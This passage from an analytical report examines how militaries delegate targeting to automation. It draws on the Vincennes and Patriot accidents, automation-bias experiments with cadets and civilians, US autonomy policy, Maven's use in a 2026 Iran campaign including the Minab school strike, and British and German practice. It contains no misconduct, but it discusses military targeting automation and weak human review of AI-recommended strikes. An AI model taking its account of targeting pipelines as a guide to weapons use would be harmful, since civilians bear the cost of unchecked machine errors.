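| 06:47 | An aircraft leaves Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away | Initially treats it as unidentified and assumed hostile |
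| 06:50 | It climbs past 6,000 feet, sending a code in Mode III, which airliners use | An operator reports a Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | It climbs past 7,000 feet | The ship reports an F-14 that it intends to engage at 20 miles; one officer suggests a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | It reaches 20 miles at about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire while the ship sends more warnings |
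| 06:53 | It climbs past 11,000 feet | Crew members report a descent; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | It is at 12,950 feet and 10 miles away at launch | The captain turns the firing key; two missiles destroy the aircraft |

All 290 people on board died. The mistaken F-14 report probably came from a device that an operator had pointed at the airfield. The device did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved away, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The assumption that the airliner was hostile came from a task-force directive to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. The regional command later ordered its staff to correct that directive.

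The reports of a descent are harder to explain. One operator made them repeatedly, although his own console would have shown a steady climb. The captain's air-defence adviser passed them on without checking the readout in front of him, and said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats. He had moved his best air-defence officer into the adviser's post, which left the usual coordinator's job to someone who had learned it only in practice and hadn't formally qualified. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that this had in effect removed a double check.

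Medical specialists who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misperceive evidence that doesn't fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474, but the computer then adopted the number 4131 from another ship, the USS *Sides*, and 4474 went to a distant American jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The recordings support part of this account. They show an operator briefly selecting a distant aircraft that was numbered 4474 and flying at 448 knots. But a mix-up over numbers can explain an answer to the captain's question more easily than it can explain one operator's repeated warnings.

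Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias against automation and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in endorsing the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Aegis showed a climbing track and a Mode III code, which were reasons to doubt the F-14 report but didn't prove the aircraft was civilian. There is little sign that the crew rejected the display because they distrusted computers. They believed each other and didn't check the display, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion.

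The *Sides*, which did not have Aegis, tracked the same airliner, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. But he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own, so he did not transmit his assessment. His overconfidence in Aegis therefore also contributed to the accident.

A correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it probably wouldn't have settled the matter, while Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The first public account was also wrong. Crowe had originally said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. A forecaster who coded the accident from that statement would have concluded that the crew had read their instruments correctly.

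### Organization or software?

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that the causes lie further back, in how the Pentagon buys software. In a waterfall process, officials first fix the requirements, contractors then design and build the system, and users test it near the end. This can lead to accidents in three ways. Developers build confusing displays because they hear too little from users, they miss conditions that users would have anticipated, and they leave known faults in place because repairs have become too expensive.

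Aegis fits this account well. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, asked for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused, partly for sensible reasons such as limited screen space and imprecise radar data, but his supervisor also said that the Navy had never requested it. During combat, operators had to compare an aircraft's altitudes at different moments, in their heads or on paper. The system also did not alert them when it changed a track's number. After the accident, Crowe recommended examining a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

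Ding's best evidence on Patriot is that the faults were already known. Identification problems had appeared in exercises, and operational tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that a robust fix had never gained enough support. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. But the British inquiry found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and the decision to fire early came from training and doctrine. Waiting would have been dangerous, however, if the target had really been a missile.

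Each explanation accounts for some facts better than others:

| Fact | Training, doctrine and command | Acquisition and software |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado crew fired within a minute | Strong: the Army taught crews to engage early and trust the system | Partial: the crew had little information with which to challenge the label |
| Patriot still confused aircraft with missiles | Partial: training left out the known fault | Strong: nobody corrected it after testing |
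| An order to get ready launched a missile | Partial: the director had lost track of the mode | Partial: automatic mode had few intermediate steps |
| The *Vincennes* crew believed a climbing aircraft was descending | Strong for the adviser's failure to check | Strong for the missing trend display and the reused track number |
| The Army and Navy preferred different modes | Strong | Weak: both systems came from a waterfall process |

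The last row matters most here because the aim is to forecast delegation rather than accidents. Two systems with the same development method and similar modes had different operating rules. The method can't explain that difference, although the systems' different targets may explain part of it.

Ding's argument still helps forecast how much crews will actually rely on automation, because even a sceptical crew may have to follow the computer's "hostile" label if the screen doesn't show the reason for it. The two explanations also overlap. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's advice to RCA came from senior officers in the project office who had never operated such systems, so the poor display partly reflected whose experience the Navy valued. Hawley blames both the Army's training and its waterfall purchasing.

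### Forecasting by service and branch

In 2002, the Army's default for choosing targets was a machine that acts unless vetoed, while the Navy's practice was closer to a machine that recommends. The two services were a full level apart on the delegation grid, so an average for the United States would have described neither. Nobody has measured how this gap compares with the usual gap between countries, but it is as large as many of the national differences that a forecaster would be asked to predict.

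The simple command-style argument again predicts poorly, since the service with the stronger tradition of independent command kept more decisions with people. Reliance on procedure is a better predictor. The Army's own board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills" over critical thinking, and the branch that trained this way delegated more. But this compares only two services, whose accidents happened 15 years apart in different wars, and analysts chose to study them because they had failed. The Army also had to defend against ballistic missiles, which would have pushed any service toward automatic fire.

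Even a whole service may be too large a unit of analysis. Hawley's examples of organizations that stay reliable under dangerous conditions include nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, both from the same Navy as the *Vincennes*. He adds that several such organizations had to build distinct subcultures, often at odds with the larger organization. A forecaster should therefore look for evidence about the branch that will operate the system, such as how long its crews stay in their jobs and whether their exercises include false alarms.

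Another service may also hold the authority to fire. After the F/A-18's loss, the U.S. Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. A forecaster who studied only the Army's habits would have missed this limit on its crews.

The services also treated error differently. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. The Navy's officers and sailors faced no discipline over the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and a US Department of Defense memorandum withdrew an administrative censure that Crist had reported. These decisions came too late to explain the accidents, but they could help predict what officers did next,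 because an Army officer who expects blame for failing to stop a machine has a reason to keep it in manual mode.

The Army later restricted automatic fire, but only for some targets. Brookings cites an Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. For Country X's navy, the forecaster should find out whether the air-defence branch's manuals treat drones like aircraft or like ballistic or anti-radiation missiles. Automatic fire is less likely if they treat drones like aircraft.

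## Testing the predictors with experiments on officers and civilians

In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same task, whereas they can't rerun an accident with a different crew. They also know the right answer and choose at random who gets bad advice.

Experiments on military AI measure approval (thinking that a military should use a system), trust (expecting the system to perform reliably) and compliance (making a decision match the system's advice). An officer may approve of a system because rivals have one, distrust it, and still follow its advice because checking takes too long. Compliance is the closest of the three to actual reliance. Approval matters more for how much formal authority the rules give AI, because voters and ministers influence those rules.

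### The aircraft-identification task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured compliance among 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In China and Russia they surveyed only city dwellers. The task had four steps:

1. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.
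2. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. The first five were easier. In the last five, one of the three features could be completely hidden.
3. After each answer, a supposed team member gave an opinion. The researchers varied at random whether this was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was correct.
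4. Participants kept or changed their answer. Sometimes no advice arrived, and the first answer stood.

The three choices in step 3 produce eight kinds of advice, and the rounds without advice are a ninth condition. The main outcome was whether participants switched their answer.

After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer. The chance peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People who were worse at the task also switched more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right.

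We can learn little about national differences from these results. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country, so the curve isn't simply the result of people in one country being both better informed about AI and more sceptical of it. But they pooled the nine countries and didn't report a switching rate for each, so we can't rank the countries. In their basic model, country, task difficulty, practice score, age, sex, education and the type of advice together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in switching. National averages could still differ by several percentage points.

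Even a large gap between Japanese and Swedish civilians would be weak evidence about their navies, because navies select their recruits, train them for years and punish some mistakes more than others.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future U.S. Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

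To measure errors, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. They sorted the results into four outcomes:

| | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Participant switched to match the AI | Automation bias | Correct use |
| Participant did not | Correct rejection | Algorithm aversion |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did:

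| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the last row, 18 percent (143 of 796) and about 8 percent (20 of 258), are higher because they count only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures also include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. The AI's correctness was random, so it was wrong in about half the rounds. Adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI barely changes the higher figures, which are the ones to use for forecasting how often someone will follow a machine that is wrong. The cadets' figure is uncertain because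 it rests on 20 errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If the AI was right in half the rounds, both groups rejected correct advice about 90 percent of the time, which is hard to believe. The study probably counted advice as followed only when a participant switched answers. Under that rule, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and then got the same answer from the AI would count as averse to algorithms, despite having no reason to switch.

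A rough calculation suggests that cadets may have been better than civilians at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right. If they did equally well in the test, a correct AI would have agreed with them in about 199 of 258 rounds, leaving 59 in which it could have fixed a mistake. They switched in 29 of those, about half. Civilians got 52 percent right in practice, which would leave about 382 rounds in which the AI could have helped. They switched in 78, about a fifth. These are only estimates, because people may do better or worse against the clock than in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

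### Why the cadets did better

Military training may not explain the result, because the cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways. Horowitz, however, told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training to reduce automation bias could work.

Some of the civilians' apparent automation bias may have been a sensible response to their own low skill. They got 52 percent right on a question with two possible answers, which is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a tested system. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a crude test of skill.

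Nationality is a more serious problem for studying differences between militaries. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one American academy. The adjusted estimate does not account for country, so it can't separate the effect of being a cadet from the effect of living in the United States.

The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became much more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI and that the average person's understanding has probably changed little. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course, and 45 percent of the 529 invited completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. They may have been more conscientious than those who ignored the invitation. More of the cadets were men (72 percent, against 43 percent of the civilians)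 and more studied science or engineering.

Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to explain the gap. Cadets scored much higher on the index of AI knowledge and experience (0.41 versus 0.25), but in the adjusted analysis this index did not predict who followed wrong advice. The gap could instead reflect admission standards, general military training or effort. Testing the same cadets when they arrive and again when they graduate would help distinguish these explanations.

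The cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about testing. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). This suggests that a forecaster should find out what a crew knows about its system's test results, because two equally disciplined crews could rely on the same software to different degrees if only one has seen the results.

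The cadets responded almost the same way to an AI adviser as to a human one (6.5 and 6.1 percent). This result is compatible with the assumption behind the command-style argument, that trust in people extends to machines, but it would also have occurred if the cadets had relied mostly on their own judgment. The experiment also included no officers from a military that practises detailed command, so it can't test the argument.

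### Trust and approval

Cadets at West Point and civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they followed its wrong advice at very different rates. The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the civilians agreed.

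In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied trust among more experienced people by surveying officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The military picks its generals and admirals from the senior officers these colleges educate. Each officer rated nine invented AI technologies used in a large war against a peer adversary. Nine features varied at random: platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country used the technology. This design, a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters by itself.

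On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), officers' average trust was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59, still slightly above neutral, when the machine was fully autonomous. They were warier of full autonomy when the system carried out strikes. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, with the highest level reducing trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Going from moderate to maximum precision increased trust by 0.11.

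International regulation increased officers' trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. This suggests that legal oversight, though it may limit what a military permits, could also make officers more willing to use what remains permitted. Whether an adversary, an ally or a partner had also adopted the technology made no difference to trust. This doesn't rule out threat as a predictor, because every officer was imagining a war against a powerful enemy, so the experiment never compared high threat with low.

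Lushenko presents the answers as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate. But the scenario described Army forces adopting a new technology in a war, so the results apply better to weapons and battlefield systems than to AI that advises a president.

Cadets also set limits on their trust. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, questions the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. According to Lushenko's summary, the cadets distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, wanted its use to comply with the law, and didn't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely.

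People can approve of a technology without trusting it. One war college officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that it is a big part of the future. Researchers who asked this officer only whether the Army should buy AI might count the officer as a supporter.

Surveys of the public mostly measure approval. Jungherr and colleagues' nine-country survey found the least support for fully autonomous lethal force. The best predictor of support for military AI was believing that AI is generally beneficial, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. Differences between countries were moderate and broadly fitted each country's geopolitical situation, which is more consistent with an explanation based on threat than with one based on deep national attitudes toward machines. But people who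 distrust Russia may differ from their compatriots in other ways, and the survey did not test whether respondents would trust a radar display when making a decision.

### Experiments in other militaries

The largest of these studies of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which, according to Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, tested a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was greatest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

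The Israelis distinguished between human and machine advice and the American cadets barely did, but this doesn't show that Israel's military culture is more suspicious of AI. The cadets were identifying an aircraft, while the Israelis were deciding whether to approve an attack that might kill civilians. The West Point study also used "algorithm aversion" to mean failing to follow correct advice, while the Israeli study used it to mean preferring a human source, which is a mistake only if the machine is at least as reliable.

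*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a 2024 Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found little effect of either kind. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI that labelled people and objects. In simple scenes, where participants were confident about what they saw, the labels made no significant difference to their choices. Horowitz and Kahn's most skilled participants likewise changed their answers less often. Crews may therefore rely on AI most when they can't judge a situation for themselves, as in the minute before a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado.

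### The missing study

Lushenko notes that researchers still lack evidence on how cultural differences affect military trust in AI. To get it, they would need to give one task to serving officers from several countries. A useful version would have five parts:

1. Recruit air-defence officers of similar rank from six militaries, with two services from some of the countries. Add civilians of similar age and education from each country, so that the difference between officers and civilians can be compared across countries.
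2. Train everyone until they identify 80 percent of aircraft correctly, so that differences in skill don't look like differences in trust.
3. Give right and wrong advice from both AI and human advisers, and count only the rounds in which the advice contradicts the first answer.
4. Tell half the participants that their superiors will blame them for shooting down a friendly aircraft, and the other half that they will be blamed for letting an enemy through. This would test whether the treatment of error changes reliance.
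5. Score each military's command style and other features from older records before anyone sees the results.

The study wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose officers in one military follow wrong advice 10 percent of the time and officers in another do so 15 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 680 usable rounds from each military. If an officer gets AI advice in ten rounds, the advice is wrong in half of them, and the officer's first answers are correct 80 percent of the time, that officer supplies about four usable rounds. The study would therefore need roughly 170 officers per military, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same officer tend to be similar.

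Explaining the gap would be harder. A thousand officers from six militaries provide only six cases of military culture, and those militaries also face different threats, which could explain the gap too. The experiments would provide no data on militaries that refuse to take part, probably including China's and Russia's.

Tests of individuals also leave out the teams and standing procedures that officers work within. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Senior officers' decisions would then cause errors even if every operator were personally sceptical. The researchers suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

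## Reading the United States and its European allies

Without a cross-national experiment on officers, a forecaster has to judge each military by its rules, history and current practice. The United States is a good place to start because Congress, journalists and former officers reveal a lot about its military.

Several relevant features of the American military predate its current AI systems. Its doctrine favours mission command, although the cases of radar and air defence give little reason to expect this to affect delegation much. Its services are strong enough to protect the work they value. Lawyers review new weapons and advise on strikes. American officers have also tended to see new technology as a way to destroy more targets with the same forces, as Adamsky says they first did with guided weapons. These features suggest that the United States will rely heavily on software that finds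 and processes targets, but will be slower to let weapons attack without human approval where that would displace pilots or infantry leaders.

### Pressure for an "AI-first" force

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy calling for an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". The same month he ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) cites this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards.

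The dispute is good evidence that civilian leaders want fewer outside limits on their actions. It is weaker evidence of what commanders will delegate, because a military can insist on the right to use a model in a weapon and still require an officer to approve each attack. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make sure no company can switch off a system that troops depend on, but it also requires AI that people can monitor and correct.

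Rushing to adopt AI could still weaken the checks. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that competition can make an organization less willing to evaluate and debate what it adopts. The Arms Control Association reports that the 2026 budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds. The West Point results suggest that less testing could also make careful crews rely on a system less.

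The new Autonomous Warfare Command may have a more lasting effect. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The memo also set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for giving the services direction on career fields in robotics. If Rosen is right about promotion, those careers will matter more than the strategy's slogans, but only after decades. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of the command. This gives the services a chance to fit the command to their existing habits.

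### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the January 2023 text is the safest guide to the rules.

That text requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment here means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the U.S. government has called "appropriate" a flexible term. A commander who sends a drone to attack vehicles in a marked area for one hour could therefore meet the requirement without seeing any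 of the vehicles.

The directive is more specific about review:

| System | Treatment under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank an operator selected | No special senior review |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack | No special senior review |
| A drone that finds and attacks vehicles without approval for each one | Three senior officials must approve it before development, and three again before fielding |
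| Software that recommends targets but is not a weapon | Outside the directive |

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must then notify Congress. An approved weapon must still stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for more input.

American practice has sometimes been more cautious than the rules require. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the policy's 2023 revision, describes an Army colonel developing counter-drone technology who thought the policy barred him from using autonomy. The policy allowed those uses and exempted them from senior review. The colonel may have absorbed a cautious culture or misread a complicated document. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision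 added a flowchart and clarifications without major new restrictions. If confusion was the main obstacle, counter-drone programs should have added autonomy fairly soon after the revision. Continued hesitation would suggest a deeper cause, such as a cautious culture.

The last row of the table matters most for the forecast, because it leaves out the software that American headquarters use every day. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover targeting software as well as the drones and missiles it directs. A House draft of the defence bill would require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's draft would write "human judgment" into law, require ways to supervise and stop a system, and require the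 military to record how it selected targets. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

### From data to an approved target

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, became a formal program of record in March 2026. Simplified, a target found with Maven passes through four stages:

1. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map.
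2. Computer vision marks objects that look like military equipment. An analyst compares a mark with other evidence, then discards it or nominates it as a target.
3. Staff check the target against lists of protected sites and estimate the harm to civilians, with advice from lawyers. Software can suggest which aircraft or battery should attack.
4. A commander with the authority to strike approves or refuses. The order goes to a unit, and new images help staff judge the damage.

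This system falls under "recommends" on the delegation grid. But an error in the first stage can pass through all the later ones, because the analyst, the lawyer and the commander may all be looking at the same wrong entry. Their three approvals then protect much less than three independent checks would.

Maven also reduces the number of people who might notice an error. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reports that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

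*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports an American intelligence official's figures for how many targets the military could process in a day. Computer vision raised the number from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. If each target needs a three-minute check, 5,000 a day would keep about ten people busy around the clock. If each needs half an hour, it would take more than 100. We therefore can't tell much about the quality of the review from the software's speed until we know how many people did the reviewing and what they checked.

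### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Steckler, they struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven could reportedly process 5,000 a day, roughly 15 times as many, so finding targets probably did not limit the bombing. Steckler adds that the speed and scale of the strikes did not bring strategic success.

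One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The deaths and Maven's use in the campaign are well established, but AI's role in this strike is not. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

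The allegations have different implications for a forecaster. Outdated intelligence can lead to civilian deaths without any AI, since a planner with a paper map could bomb a school that a target list still describes as a barracks. It is evidence of reliance on AI only if staff accepted the entry because it came through Maven, or because the pace left them no time to look at a recent image. If someone raised a warning and a superior dismissed it, the failure was mainly one of command. The Pentagon's records could distinguish these cases by showing who opened which images, for how long, and what happened to any objection.

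Amodei's statement describes only formal authority. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Until investigators publish findings, the Minab strike is a reason to be less certain about American reliance on Maven, but it shouldn't move the estimate far in either direction.

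### Why units may not follow

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight barriers to AI in the American military: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration and oversight. He interviewed officials, engineers and people with experience in Ukraine, and used autonomous drones as his main case.

His best example of culture comes from his own branch. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its brigade commander said this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to make the pairing permanent, but it treated the drone, the Shadow, as an extra sensor for helicopter pilots. One officer described the aim as giving drone operators "a gun pilot mentality". In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre warned that too many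 drones would start taking money from crewed aircraft.

The Shadow was ageing, and units began deploying without it, but the Army continued the program until 2025. Steckler writes that his own squadron won an award as the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and that the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing after announcing its end.

This fits the service-identity prediction well, because aviators accepted drones as long as pilots stayed in charge. Equipment also explains part of it, since leaving an obsolete drone at home may be sensible, but equipment doesn't explain why the Army kept reporting success. Steckler blames a culture in which people who report success get promoted and junior leaders have few ways to object. A forecaster should therefore discount awards, demonstrations and official articles about AI, and look at what units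 take when they deploy.

Bureaucracy can have the same effect without cultural resistance. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator program. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. The program relied on the military services for money and contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while many Ukrainian drones cost less than $1,000.

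Targeting software faces fewer of these barriers because it doesn't need mass production or replace pilots. But according to CSIS, the Navy, Air Force and Army are each still building their own system on top of Maven or beside it, even though Maven is the official core system.

Some officers also object on principle. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so he authorized fire that wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI might have flagged a contradiction, but he opposes letting it make the decision to fire in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean. We can't infer what most infantry leaders think from one officer's essay, but it suggests that an American forecast should separate ground combat from air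 and naval defence.

Steckler expects a total war with a country such as China to remove most of the barriers, though not the technical and industrial ones. Forecasts for the United States should therefore depend on whether it is fighting such a war.

### Germany and Britain

Germany and Britain both teach mission command, which the British Army adopted as doctrine in the 1980s. If command style were decisive, they should have treated new weapons similarly.

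Britain and Germany adopted armed drones at very different times. The Royal Air Force first fired weapons from a Reaper drone over Afghanistan in 2008. In Germany, the Social Democrats withheld support for arming the military's leased Heron drones in 2020, and parliamentary committees approved the missiles only in April 2022. A person still makes the decisions with a remotely piloted drone, so the dispute wasn't about delegation, but it shows how much more easily German politicians can stop a weapon their officers want. The approval came weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, which seems to support the view that threats drive these decisions. However, the governing parties had already accepted armed drones in their coalition agreement of November 2021.

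German caution comes partly from the country's institutions. The Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad, while a British government can legally send forces without a vote. The Bundeswehr's leadership philosophy, *Innere Führung*, treats soldiers as citizens in uniform who answer to the law and their conscience. This might make a German officer more willing to question a recommended target, but nobody has published the rejection rates needed to test that prediction.

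Germany's record in dealing with officers' errors is mixed. In 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan, relying largely on one informant, and the bombs killed dozens of civilians. A minister lost his job over the affair, but prosecutors dropped the case against Klein, and the army later promoted him to general. German officers could conclude that a wrongful strike brings years of scrutiny, or that the career of an officer who acts in good faith will survive it.

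The United States and its European allies differ less in their stated limits on autonomous weapons than in their politics. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. It also says that a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react. The British phrase is therefore about as flexible as the American one, and permits the two highest levels of the delegation grid in some circumstances.

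France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021, but defined them as systems able to change their own rules of engagement without human assessment. It accepted research on "partially autonomous" lethal weapons under certain conditions. By this definition, a French system could choose targets within fixed limits without counting as fully autonomous.

Germany and Britain also have reasons to delegate more. In 2025, Germany began trials of loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find something to attack. Britain's Strategic Defence Review that year called for a "digital targeting web", a network linking sensors to weapons, by 2027. NATO also bought a version of Maven for its own command in 2025, so officers from all these countries can now work with similar software.

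### Placing the three militaries

The placements below are judgements for late 2026. High confidence means roughly a 90 percent chance that the level is right, medium roughly 70 percent, and low roughly 55 percent.

| Military and decision | Formal authority | Actual reliance | What would change the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: planned strikes using Maven | Recommends (high) | Close to acting unless vetoed (low) | Minab findings or an audit showing that staff often rejected recommendations |
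| United States: defence against ballistic missiles | Acts unless vetoed (high) | Acts unless vetoed (high) | An order returning crews to manual fire |
| United States: drones attacking ground targets | Recommends (medium) | Recommends (medium) | A report to Congress that units have deployed a drone that attacks without approval |
| Britain: planned strikes | Recommends (high) | Recommends (low) | Exercise records showing approvals too fast for a real check |
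| Britain: ships' defence against missiles | Acts unless vetoed (medium) | Acts unless vetoed (medium) | A naval manual requiring approval for each shot |
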